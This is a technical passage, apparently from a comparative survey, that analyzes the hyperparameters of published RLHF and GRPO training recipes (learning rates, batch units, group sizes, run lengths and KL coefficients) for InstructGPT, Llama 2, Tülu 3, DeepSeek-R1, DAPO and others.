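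Ai2 first tried PPO with a learning rate of 1e-6, following earlier work, and later used 3e-7 for its 8B model. At 70B, it found that higher rates could make the KL divergence explode early and reduce average scores, so it used 1e-7. The 70B policy then changed little during training, with a KL divergence well below 1, which Ai2 attributes to the low rate. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose only from 62.3 to 63.0, while the 8B model's rose from 42.0 to 43.7.

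For the 405B model, Ai2 did little tuning and kept the learning rate at 1e-7, citing earlier models whose developers had also used lower rates for larger models. The MATH score rose by more than five points after 25 updates, so 1e-7 isn't always too low to be useful, even though no weight could have moved by much more than 2.5e-6. The 405B run used larger batches and only MATH problems, and either difference might explain why it gained more than the 70B run.

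*Llama 2* doesn't explain how Meta chose a learning rate of 1e-6, and the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't explain its rate of 3e-6. The second stage of R1's reinforcement learning probably also used 3e-6, since it kept most settings from the first stage and the main change was a lower sampling temperature. The DAPO team doesn't explain its rate either. It tested its changes to GRPO one after another, and the learning rate wasn't among them.

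The best learning rate may depend on the dataset as well as the model. Ai2 compared rates for direct preference optimization at 70B on two mixtures of preference data. On the first, 5e-7 gave a higher average score than 2e-7 (72.7 against 71.2). On the second, 2e-7 gave the higher score (74.4 against 71.1). These appear to be single runs, so part of the reversal may be noise.

### Does model size explain the spread?

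Ai2 and OpenAI both used or tried lower rates for their largest models, so size is a natural explanation for the differences between recipes. But models of similar size have very different rates:

- Around 7B, Ai2 used 3e-7, Meta 1e-6, and the team behind *The N+ Implementation Details* 3e-6.
- At 70B, Ai2 used 1e-7 and Meta 1e-6.
- Above 400B, Ai2 used 1e-7 for a 405B model and DeepSeek 3e-6 for a 671B model.

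The gap is tenfold in the first two groups and thirtyfold in the third. R1's learning rate is three times that of the 32B DAPO model, which is close in size if R1 is counted by the 37B parameters it activates per token. Within a single team's recipe, the stated rates differ by at most a factor of three across model sizes, and Meta used the same rate from 7B to 70B.

The kind of reward doesn't explain the differences in learning rate either. Meta's rewards came from human preferences and the DAPO team's from rules, but both used 1e-6. The starting model may matter more. Ai2 started from models it had already trained on preferences and wanted to improve mathematics and instruction following without losing other abilities, which would explain its low rates. DeepSeek's higher rate for R1-Zero would fit too, since it started from a base model that had to learn to reason at length. However, the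 DAPO team also started from a base model and used a third of DeepSeek's rate.

The number of updates varies even more than the learning rate. Multiplying the two gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move if every update pushes it in the same direction. For R1-Zero, with 10,400 updates at 3e-6, the limit is about 0.03, assuming an optimizer like Adam. For *Llama 2*, with 200 to 400 iterations of eight updates each, it is between 0.0016 and 0.0032. For the 405B Tülu model, with 75 updates, it is at most 0.0000075. R1-Zero's learning rate was 30 times that of the 405B model, but its limit is about 4,000 times as high. Real weights move much less, since successive updates partly cancel.

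### Critic learning rates

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's critic at a learning rate of 9e-6 for the 1.3B and 6B policies, the same rate it had used for the reward model that supplied the critic's starting weights. It lowered the rate to 5e-6 for the 175B policy. The critic was still a 6B model, so its size can't be the reason. OpenAI may have wanted the critic to change more slowly because the policy did, but Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the choice.

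At 175B, the critic's learning rate was between 1.3 and 2 times the policy's. A higher rate makes sense because the critic must track the policy's changing expected reward, and its errors affect every advantage estimate.

Ai2 used one learning rate for the policy and the critic, and multiplied the critic's loss by 0.1. With Adam, this factor barely slows the training of a separate critic network like Ai2's, because it shrinks $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equally and cancels out. It would still matter if the program clipped the gradients of both networks together, because a large critic gradient would then shrink the policy's gradient too. If the two networks shared weights, the factor would set the balance between their losses.

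### Warm-up, decay and weight averaging

A warm-up keeps the learning rate low at the start of training, when Adam's averages are based on only a few noisy gradients. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 80 updates and DAPO's lasted 320, counting every update within a rollout. Ai2 tried both a warm-up over the first tenth of training and no warm-up, and made different choices for its two smaller models.

With a constant rate, a run can continue as long as it keeps improving. Meta stopped its runs based on results on held-out prompts, which fits this approach. A decaying rate depends on the planned length of the run. Ai2's settings for the 405B model allow for about 160 updates, but it ran out of compute after 75. If the linear schedule was set to decay to zero, the rate at that point was still about 5.4e-8, more than half its starting value. A reader who saw only the listed settings would assume the schedule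 had finished.

OpenAI kept the learning rate constant and maintained an exponential moving average of the weights with a decay of 0.992. The average covers roughly the last 125 sets of weights and smooths out the fluctuations that a constant rate leaves at the end of a run, much as a decaying rate would. OpenAI doesn't specify in the appendix whether it updated the average after every minibatch, in which case it covers about 16 of the run's 500 iterations, or after every iteration, in which case it covers about a quarter of the run. None of the other recipes lists weight averaging among its main settings.

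### Optimizer constants

| Recipe | Optimizer | $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | $\epsilon$ | Weight decay | Gradient norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Adam | 0.9, 0.95 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's assistant | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Llama 2* | AdamW | 0.9, 0.95 | 1e-5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | – | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| Tülu 3 | – | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | – | – | – | – | – |
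| DAPO | AdamW | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI and Meta both set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, while software libraries usually default to 0.999. Adam estimates the gradient's typical size from roughly the last 20 updates at 0.95 and the last 1,000 at 0.999, which is more updates than a short run contains. The lower value lets the estimate adapt faster when gradients grow or shrink, but makes it noisier.

Weight decay in AdamW shrinks every weight at each update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. With Meta's values, that fraction is one part in ten million. Over the longest *Llama 2* runs, of about 3,200 updates, this adds up to 0.03 percent. Leaving weight decay out of such a run would probably make no noticeable difference.

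Meta's $\epsilon$ of 1e-5 is large enough to shrink Adam's steps considerably, whereas a common default, 1e-8, is too small to affect most steps. Meta also limited the norm of the gradient, its total length across all weights, to 1.0. If a 70B model reaches that limit, the root-mean-square gradient per weight is about 3.8e-6, which is smaller than $\epsilon$. The denominator in Adam's formula is then mostly $\epsilon$, and the average step is at most about 27 percent of the learning rate. The same calculation for a 7B model gives 54 percent.

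This assumes that Meta applied the limit to the whole gradient, as is usual. If it did, the larger *Llama 2* models probably took smaller steps than the smaller ones despite having the same learning rate. In that case, using Meta's learning rate of 1e-6 with a default $\epsilon$ could also produce noticeably larger steps than Meta's.

### Why LoRA rates are not comparable

In LoRA, the program replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ by

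$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

and trains only $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}}\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times d_{\text{in}}$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than either dimension, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the model is initially unchanged. Yin and colleagues used a rank of 32 and an $\alpha$ of 64, which multiplies the product $BA$ by 2.

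The learning rate applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$, and the change in $W$ depends on the other settings as well. At the first update $A$ receives no gradient, because $B$ is zero. Adam moves each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$. Each entry of $W$ then changes by the sum of $r$ products, each an entry of $A$ times $\pm\eta$, multiplied by $\alpha/r$. If the signs are effectively random and the entries of $A$ have a typical size $\sigma$, the result is about

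$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\cdot\eta\,\sigma\sqrt{r}=\frac{\alpha\,\eta\,\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}$$

With a LoRA learning rate of 1e-5 and entries of $A$ around 0.01, the first step is 1.1e-6, close to that of a full-weight run at DAPO's rate of 1e-6. The two rates can't be compared directly, because they differ tenfold while the first steps are about the same size. Later steps are harder to compare, because $A$ starts to change too and $B$ is no longer zero. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the first step, and quadrupling the rank at a fixed $\alpha$ halves it, so even two LoRA rates are comparable only if the rank and $\alpha$ are known.

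Some LoRA variants change this conversion. rsLoRA divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$, which makes the first step 5.7 times as large at a rank of 32. LoRA+ gives $B$ a higher learning rate than $A$. In experiments by Yin and colleagues on a 1.5B reasoning model, rsLoRA's larger step made little difference to the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.3 percent, compared with 42.5 for standard LoRA. LoRA+ averaged 43.9, and the model averaged 40.5 before training.

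Yin and colleagues took their learning rate of 1e-5 from earlier work on LoRA and describe it as uniform across methods. If that includes their full-weight baseline, the baseline used DAPO's algorithm at ten times DAPO's learning rate. DoRA, a LoRA variant, scored 46.6, above the baseline's average of 44.9. They report that varying the learning rate supported their conclusions, but a fair comparison of DoRA with full-weight training would need a rate tuned separately for each.

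## Batch size, samples per prompt and updates per batch

The learning rate limits how far a single update moves the policy. The batch settings determine how many updates a run makes, how many responses each update averages over, and how old those responses are when the update uses them. Developers report these settings in different units, so comparing the published numbers requires converting them first.

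Four numbers describe what happens to a rollout: the number of prompts $P$, the number of responses to each prompt $G$, the number of responses in a minibatch $M$, and the number of inner epochs $E$. Together they give

$$\text{updates per rollout}=\frac{P\times G\times E}{M}$$

AlpacaFarm generated 512 responses at a time and trained on them twice in minibatches of 256, which makes 4 updates per rollout.

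| Recipe | Prompts per rollout | Responses per prompt | Responses per update | Inner epochs | Updates per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 512 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| Anthropic's assistant | – | – | – | 1, 2 or 4 | – |
| AlpacaFarm | 512 | 1 | 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 224 | 1 | 224 | 4 | 4 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 640 | 1 | 640 | 4 | 4 |
| R1-Zero, and R1's first stage, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 512 | 16 | 512 | 1 | 16 |
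| *DAPO* | 512 | 16 | 512 | 1 | 16 |

The table's value of one response per prompt in each rollout for InstructGPT, AlpacaFarm and Tülu 3 is an assumption, but it fits how these papers count episodes and passes over the data. A dash means the main list of reinforcement learning settings has no value for that entry.

### InstructGPT's batches

OpenAI trained every InstructGPT policy for 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one response to one prompt. Each iteration used a rollout batch of 512 episodes, so a run took 500 iterations. OpenAI split each batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 and went through them once, so a run made about 4,000 updates and each response contributed to one of them. The prompt set had 31,144 prompts, so the policy answered each one about eight times, at different stages of training.

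Every update also included pretraining text, at a ratio of eight examples per episode, or 512 for each minibatch of 64 responses. OpenAI chose that ratio as a compromise. With four examples per episode, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. Eight examples per episode doubled the training time compared with a run without pretraining text.

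For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested rollout batches of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 on the 1.3B policy, and 512 did best in human evaluations. With that size fixed, it tried minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64. A minibatch of 32 was slightly better than 64, but OpenAI chose 64 for the final models because the larger size used the GPUs more fully. A minibatch of 32 would have given 16 updates per rollout batch, the same number as R1-Zero and DAPO.

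Both best values lie inside the range OpenAI tested, so neither search obviously stopped too early. The results are hard to carry over to other recipes, though, because changing a batch size changes other things too. With 256,000 episodes, a minibatch of 64 gives 4,000 updates and a minibatch of 8 gives 32,000. Adam's steps don't shrink much when the gradient gets noisier, so at a fixed learning rate the run with more updates can move the weights further. A smaller minibatch therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate, and 32 may have been best only at the learning rate OpenAI used.

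The sweep of rollout batches is harder still to interpret, because Ouyang and colleagues don't say which minibatch size they used in it. If it was always 64, every run made 4,000 updates, and the runs differed only in how often the policy generated new responses. It did so after every update with a batch of 64, and after every 16 updates with a batch of 1,024. It would then be surprising that the freshest data didn't give the best results. If the minibatch grew with the batch, larger batches meant fewer and less noisy updates, and the sweep measured the effect of those changes rather than of fresher data.

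OpenAI also tried training the 1.3B policy for longer and found no benefit beyond 256,000 episodes. In three runs of 512,000 episodes with different random seeds, scores on the reading comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuAD 2.0 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Ouyang and colleagues left open whether a larger model or more distinct prompts would make longer training worthwhile.

### Inner epochs

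OpenAI divided each InstructGPT rollout into eight minibatches and made one update on each. For the 8B Tülu 3 model, Ai2 put all 224 responses in a rollout into a single minibatch and trained on it four times. In both recipes, the policy has changed by the time it makes the last update on a rollout. But InstructGPT's last update used responses that the policy had not trained on before, whereas Tülu 3's used the same responses for the fourth time, which makes it easier to overfit to that sample.

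The responses Ai2 trained on were also older than the table suggests. Its policy always trained on the second-latest batch, so with four updates per batch, a response was about four updates old at its first use and seven at its last. The last minibatch of each rollout was seven updates old in InstructGPT and 15 updates old in R1-Zero and DAPO.

Ai2 generated 300,000 responses and used each one once when it trained against a reward model, but planned 100,000 responses and used each one four times when it trained with verifiable, rule-based rewards. The second setup generates a third as many responses and makes about a third more updates. Comparing the two rewards under Ai2's settings therefore also compares fresh data with reused data.

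Anthropic varied the number of inner epochs by experiment. It used one when comparing policies of different sizes, two when testing how robust its reward models were, and four for the "online" model, for which it kept collecting new human comparisons. It found that more inner epochs typically made training more stable. This is unexpected, since reuse makes the data older, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. PPO's clipping may limit updates more when each rollout is reused for more epochs, because clipping has no effect until the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the responses.

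Meta's PPO runs for Llama 2 made eight updates per rollout, like InstructGPT's, for a total of 1,600 to 3,200.

### R1-Zero's steps and rollouts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 responses per step, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Each rollout produced 8,192 responses, which DeepSeek split into 16 minibatches and trained on once. A rollout therefore covered 512 questions and supplied the data for 16 steps.

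The run took 10,400 steps, and a chart caption in *DeepSeek-R1* defines a step as a single policy update. At 16 updates per rollout, the run had 650 rollouts and trained the policy on 10,400 × 512 = 5,324,800 responses. Without the caption, a reader could mistake a step for a whole rollout and calculate 85 million responses, 16 times too many.

R1-Zero trained on about 21 times as many responses as InstructGPT, almost entirely because it sampled more responses per prompt. It used 332,800 prompts, counting repeats, which is only 30 percent more than InstructGPT's 256,000. It also made 2.6 times as many updates as InstructGPT. DeepSeek reports that the run lasted 1.6 epochs, which implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions.

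DeepSeek says that each step had 32 unique questions, but also that the program split the 8,192 responses into minibatches at random. These statements are consistent only if the program kept all 16 responses to a question together and shuffled the questions. If it had shuffled individual responses, an average minibatch of 512 would have contained responses to about 330 different questions.

Splitting a group across minibatches changes the updates but not the advantages, provided that the program computed the advantages before the split. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so a single update on a whole group raises the probability of the better responses to a question and lowers that of the worse ones. If the group is split, one update may contain only a successful response to the question and a later update only the failures. Someone reimplementing the recipe would have to guess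 which version DeepSeek used.

DeepSeek says it used large rollouts to speed up training. When a training program waits for a whole batch to finish, the longest responses hold it up, and the DAPO team notes that these usually dominate generation time. With 16 updates per rollout, the program waits for the slowest response once instead of 16 times, but the later updates use older data. A guide from verl (2025), the open-source training library that the DAPO team used, likewise says that a larger batch means fewer rollouts but more drift between the policy that generated the responses and the one being trained.

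R1's first reinforcement learning stage used the same batch sizes. If the second stage did too, it used 870,400 responses over 1,700 steps, including 204,800 in the final 400 steps, when DeepSeek added the reward models' scores.

### The two meanings of 512 in DAPO

*DAPO* uses a prompt batch size of 512 with 16 responses per prompt, so each rollout contains 8,192 responses. Its "mini-batch size" of 512 must count responses, because the paper also reports 16 gradient updates per rollout, and 8,192 / 16 = 512. If the minibatch held 512 prompts, it would contain the entire rollout, and there would be only one update.

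The structure is then identical to R1-Zero's: 512 prompts and 8,192 responses per rollout, with 16 updates of 512 responses each.

Copying a paper's batch sizes into the software can easily produce a different run, because a batch size may count either prompts or responses. In verl, `train_batch_size` counts prompts. So does `ppo_mini_batch_size`, as Trinity-RFT's *Align configuration with veRL* shows. This guide converts verl settings for Trinity-RFT, another library that uses verl for its training. It multiplies the value by the number of responses per prompt, so a setting of 256 with 8 responses per prompt puts 2,048 responses into each update. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* is less clear. It says the sampled responses are split into minibatches of that size, which sounds as if the setting counted responses.

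By that convention, DAPO's minibatch of 512 responses corresponds to a setting of 32. A user who enters 512, the number printed in the paper, won't see a crash but will get one update per rollout instead of 16, averaged over all 8,192 responses. The clip range then has no effect, because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the responses.

NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* avoids part of the problem by putting the units in the names of its settings, `num_prompts_per_step` (512) and `num_generations_per_prompt` (16). However, its "step" is a whole rollout, while DeepSeek's is a single update, so NVIDIA has 512 prompts per step and DeepSeek has 32. ICLR Blogposts' *Effect of Parallel Environments and Rollout Steps in PPO* warns that PPO libraries in general, not just those for language models, differ in what they mean by "batch size".

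DAPO also generates more responses than it trains on, because it discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples others to replace them. The example configuration in verl's *Recipe* (2025) generates responses to 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512. At 16 responses per prompt, it generates at least 24,576 responses for every 8,192 used in training. The DAPO paper reports beating DeepSeek's 32B result with half as many training steps, but its chart counts updates, and a run with half the updates can still require generating more responses.

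### Group size

GRPO and DAPO have no critic, so they need several responses per prompt to estimate the expected reward. The verl guide lists 64 responses per prompt as typical for GRPO and 16 for DAPO. The number can vary for the same algorithm; R1-Zero, for example, used GRPO with 16.

A larger group gives a more accurate baseline. If the policy solves a problem half the time and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward has a standard error of 0.125 with 16 responses and 0.0625 with 64. A larger group also reinforces rare successes more strongly. A single correct response in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for 16 responses and 7.9 for 64.

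But if the number of responses per rollout is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. A rollout of 8,192 responses can hold 512 groups of 16 or 128 groups of 64. A group of $G$ responses helps only if it contains both correct and incorrect ones, which happens with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$ when the policy solves the problem with probability $p$. The table gives the expected number of useful prompts per rollout, assuming all prompts are equally hard.

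| Chance of solving a prompt | Useful prompts, groups of 16 | Useful prompts, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 128 |
| 10% | 417 | 128 |
| 1% | 76 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 8 |

Groups of 16 provide at least as many useful prompts as larger groups at every level of difficulty, with the biggest advantage on prompts of moderate difficulty. On very hard prompts the two sizes are about equal, because the result then depends on the total number of attempts. Larger groups are more likely to produce a success on a particular hard prompt, which helps when the dataset has few such prompts. DAPO tests its changes to GRPO but not the group size, so its results don't show whether 16 was a good choice.

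Group size also affects how much information an update gets from its responses. R1-Zero and DAPO average each update over 512 responses, eight times as many as InstructGPT, which would reduce random noise in the gradient by a factor of about 2.8 if the responses were independent. If the program keeps groups together, however, those responses answer only 32 different prompts, half as many as in an InstructGPT minibatch. The update then has a precise comparison for each prompt but covers a narrower range of prompts.

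### Length of the runs

The table below gives the length of each run in the same units. The figures for Tülu 3 are the planned lengths. Ai2 released intermediate checkpoints rather than the final ones, so the published models had less training than the table shows.

| Recipe | Rollouts | Updates | Responses | Distinct prompts | Responses per distinct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 500 | 4,000 | 256,000 | 31,144 | 8 |
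| AlpacaFarm | 390 | 1,560 | 199,680 | About 20,000 | 10 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 446 | 1,786 | 100,000 | 29,946 | 3 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 625 | 2,500 | 400,000 | 29,946 | 13 |
| R1-Zero | 650 | 10,400 | 5,324,800 | About 208,000 | 26 |

The number of rollouts ranges only from 390 to 650, although the number of responses varies by a factor of 53 and the number of updates by a factor of 7. Llama 2 is close, with 200 to 400 rollouts. R1-Zero is an outlier because of what it did with each rollout, not because it had many more of them. InstructGPT's 500 rollouts are consistent with OpenAI's finding that longer training didn't help its 1.3B policy, but that finding may not apply to the other recipes. With so few recipes, the similarity in rollout counts may be a coincidence.

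AlpacaFarm and R1-Zero count training steps differently. AlpacaFarm reports 390 PPO steps, each a rollout with four updates, while R1-Zero reports 10,400 steps, each a single update. R1-Zero's step count is 27 times as high, but its run was only about seven times as long in updates and less than twice as long in rollouts.

Recipes with and without groups differ less in the last column. InstructGPT sampled one response to a prompt at a time but used each prompt about eight times, while R1-Zero sampled 16 at once and used each question 1.6 times on average. InstructGPT's responses to a prompt came from different versions of the policy, so the training program could not have compared them directly, as GRPO does with the responses in a group. The repeated passes did let later versions of the policy respond to the same prompt.

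DAPO's dataset has about 17,000 prompts, so one pass through it takes 33 rollouts, or about 530 updates, if no prompts are discarded. A run with as many rollouts as R1-Zero's would go through the dataset about 20 times.

Anthropic's list of settings doesn't include the total length of training, but Anthropic had far more prompts than OpenAI, with 137,000 from its human comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model. It found that the policy learned about equally efficiently from both kinds and combined them for variety. A run as long as InstructGPT's would have used each of the 506,000 prompts at most once.

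### Why 512 keeps recurring

InstructGPT, AlpacaFarm, R1-Zero and DAPO all use 512 prompts per rollout. In InstructGPT and AlpacaFarm, 512 is also the number of responses in a rollout batch, while in R1-Zero and DAPO it is the number of responses in a minibatch. InstructGPT also uses 512 pretraining examples per update.

Batch sizes are often powers of two partly because developers spread a batch over many GPUs, usually eight to a server, and powers of two divide evenly among them. verl reproduced DAPO on 16 servers with eight GPUs each, so each GPU's share was 64 responses per rollout and 4 per update. Powers of two are convenient but not required, and Ai2 has used batches of 224 and 640.

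R1-Zero and DAPO both use 512 prompts per rollout and 512 responses per minibatch. These two numbers must be equal because both recipes sample 16 responses per prompt and make 16 updates per rollout. With one inner epoch, the number of prompts times the group size equals the number of updates times the minibatch size, so the two 16s cancel.

InstructGPT's sweep therefore gives little support to the later values, even though its best batch size was 512. R1-Zero and DAPO match that batch size only in prompts per rollout. Their rollouts hold 8,192 responses, eight times the largest batch OpenAI tried, and their minibatches of 512 are eight times its largest minibatch.

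## KL coefficients and the treatment of the reference model

The KL coefficient β determines how heavily a recipe penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model during training. Published values range from 0.001 to 0.07, and DAPO uses no penalty. A larger value doesn't necessarily mean a stronger penalty, because the recipes use rewards on different scales and apply the penalty at different points in the calculation.

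### The reported coefficients

PPO recipes subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO recipes add it to the loss, which training minimizes. "Whitened" scores are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Recipe | β | Where the penalty sits | Scale of the reward | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Reward | Raw score, shifted so that labelers' sample answers average 0 | Fixed |
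| Anthropic's assistant | 0.001 | Reward | Raw score | Fixed |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Reward | Whitened score | Fixed |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Reward | Whitened score | Fixed |
| AlpacaFarm, human preferences | 0.02 | Reward | Raw score | Fixed |
| AlpacaFarm, simulated preferences | 0.002 | Reward | Raw score | Fixed |
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04, as usually cited | Loss | Normalized within each group | Fixed; iterative versions can replace it |
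| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.05 | Reward | 10 if correct, 0 if not | Fixed |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.07 | Reward | 10 if correct, 0 if not | Fixed |
| R1-Zero, and R1's first stage, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Loss | Normalized within each group | Replaced every 400 updates |
| *DAPO* | None | – | 1 if correct, −1 if not, then normalized within each group | None |

The coefficients show no consistent relation to model size. OpenAI used 0.02 for all three InstructGPT policies, Meta halved its coefficient for the two larger Llama 2 models, and Ai2 used a higher coefficient at 70B than at 8B.

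Ai2 gives the KL coefficient β for the 70B model as 0.07 in a table caption and 0.7 in the text. The smaller value is more plausible, because Ai2's listed sweeps stop at 0.1 and its extra trials for the 8B model stop at 0.15. However, the caption may also be unreliable, since it gives 0.07 as the warm-up fraction too, where the text gives 0.1. The choice of β probably mattered little in this run, because the policy's KL divergence stayed below 1. A coefficient of 0.07 therefore reduced the reward by less than 0.07 points, compared with the 10 points given for a correct answer.

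InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant allow the most direct comparison because both teams used raw reward-model scores and related them to preferences by the same formula. At a KL divergence of 100 nats, OpenAI's coefficient subtracts 2 points from the reward and Anthropic's subtracts 0.1. Under that formula, a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88 percent preference and a 0.1-point lead to 52.5 percent.

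The KL divergence between Anthropic's policies and the reference model typically stayed below 100 nats. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the KL penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Another of Anthropic's findings helps to show how β translates into distance. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence $D$. Near the starting point, a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size but changes $D$ in proportion to its square. If the gain in reward is $a\sqrt{D}$ for some constant $a$, the policy maximizes

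$$a\sqrt{D}-\beta D,\qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad D=\left(\frac{a}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Halving β therefore lets the policy move four times as far, as long as the relation holds. At the point where reward minus the penalty is highest, the gain in reward is $2\beta D$. With Anthropic's coefficient, the penalty would stop a policy at 100 nats only if the policy had gained no more than 0.2 points by then, compared with 4 points for OpenAI's coefficient.

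### InstructGPT's search for β

OpenAI trained policies with different KL coefficients, keeping pretraining text in the training mix, and had people rate the outputs. Ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 and 0.02.

Both failures make sense. With a KL coefficient of 0, no KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With a coefficient of 2, a drift of half a nat from the reference model lowers the reward by a full point, so the policy can hardly change.

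The poor result at 0 seems to conflict with Anthropic's suggestion that the penalty may be unnecessary. Differences in reward model quality may explain this, since the penalty would matter less with a more reliable reward model. OpenAI trained for 256,000 episodes against a 6B reward model. Anthropic used reward models of up to 52B and found that larger ones were harder to exploit. In one of its tests, scores from the training reward model and a held-out one agreed until about 150,000 samples. Anthropic chose its coefficient after hyperparameter scans, but it doesn't report how a policy trained with no penalty performed.

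### Pretraining text as a second restraint

The KL penalty didn't prevent InstructGPT from losing some of GPT-3's abilities, so OpenAI added ordinary text prediction to the training. The table compares 175B models given a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO without pretraining text | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
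| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

When the prompt had no solved examples, training with pretraining text recovered less of the lost performance. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 in this setting, the policy trained without pretraining text scored 13.1, and the policy trained with it scored 15.2.

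OpenAI swept the weight on the pretraining loss and chose 27.8, which worked well for all three model sizes. On the 1.3B model, weights of 20 or more reversed the performance declines on SQuAD and DROP. Higher weights also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but human ratings hardly changed.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a larger β as a simpler alternative to the pretraining term, since it needs no extra data. On the 1.3B model, they removed that term and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. The reference in these runs was the original GPT-3, so the policy wasn't being kept close to a fine-tuned model that had already lost some ability. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference gave similar results.

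The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. OpenAI's prompts came from its customers, who mostly wanted text generation, open-ended answers and brainstorming. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still change on reading comprehension tests, because all tasks share the same weights. The penalty also discourages every change in the responses, including improvements. The text term trains the model on much more varied writing and discourages only changes that make it worse at predicting that writing.

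The later recipes in the table dropped the pretraining loss. Anthropic lists this as a difference between its method and OpenAI's. It may have been able to omit the loss because its 13B and 52B models did better after RLHF on tests without solved examples and about equally well on tests with them. Its smaller models lost ability, so whether the loss is worth including may depend on model size. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains models to be helpful within safety limits, still describes a pipeline with both a pretraining loss and a per-token KL penalty in the reward.

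### Why equal coefficients can mean different pressure

Suppose a change to the policy raises its average reward by one point and its KL divergence from the reference model by 30 nats. With a β of 0.02, the KL penalty is 0.6 points, so the change still improves the objective. The table shows the effect of multiplying every reward by a constant, which doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses.

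| Reward scale | β | Gain in reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Ten times larger | 0.02 | 10.0 | 0.6 | +9.4 |
| Ten times smaller | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Ten times smaller | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.04 |

The same coefficient allows the change on two of the scales and prevents it on the third. Dividing β by ten along with the rewards restores the original balance, which depends only on the ratio of β to the reward scale. Adding a constant to every reward, as OpenAI did, does not affect the balance because it leaves the differences in reward between responses unchanged.

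AlpacaFarm uses a KL coefficient β of 0.02 for human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones, a tenfold difference. The researchers tuned β separately for each kind of preference data, and they note that the right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops.

The simulated labels probably produced smaller rewards, because the simulator flipped a quarter of them to imitate human inconsistency. If the simulated annotators would prefer a response 90 percent of the time, the flipping reduces that to 70 percent. A reward model that matched these rates would give the response a lead of 0.85 points instead of 2.2. This accounts for a factor of 2.6, so the rest of the difference must have other causes, such as when training stopped or how noisy the human labels were. Someone who used a coefficient of 0.02 in a simulated run would still have applied ten times the penalty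 that AlpacaFarm found suitable.

Tülu 3 has the highest coefficients in the table largely because of its reward scale. Ai2 gave 10 points for a correct answer, a number it chose in pilot experiments. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a β of 0.005 would give the 8B model the same balance between reward and KL penalty.

Normalization removes some of these differences if it happens before the penalty is subtracted. Meta whitened its scores first, partly to balance them against the penalty, so multiplying every raw score by ten would have changed nothing. Ai2 normalized advantages after subtracting the penalty, which scaled the reward and the penalty together and left their ratio unchanged.

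GRPO normalizes rewards before the KL penalty enters the loss, so it makes no difference that DAPO scores wrong answers as −1 and other recipes score them as 0. But GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty varies between prompts. When half the responses to a prompt are correct, the advantages of a correct and an incorrect response differ by 2. When only one of 16 is correct, they differ by 4.1, and the same β is about half as strong relative to the reward. When every response gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the penalty acts on that prompt.

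Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss matters even more. If a 1,000-token response drifts from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token, the total drift is 50 nats. In PPO with a β of 0.02 and no discounting, the penalties across the response lower the first token's return by 1 point, before subtracting the critic's estimate.

In GRPO, each token's penalty acts only on that token. Differentiating the GRPO penalty gives the weight with which the first update after a rollout raises or lowers the log-probability of a sampled token:

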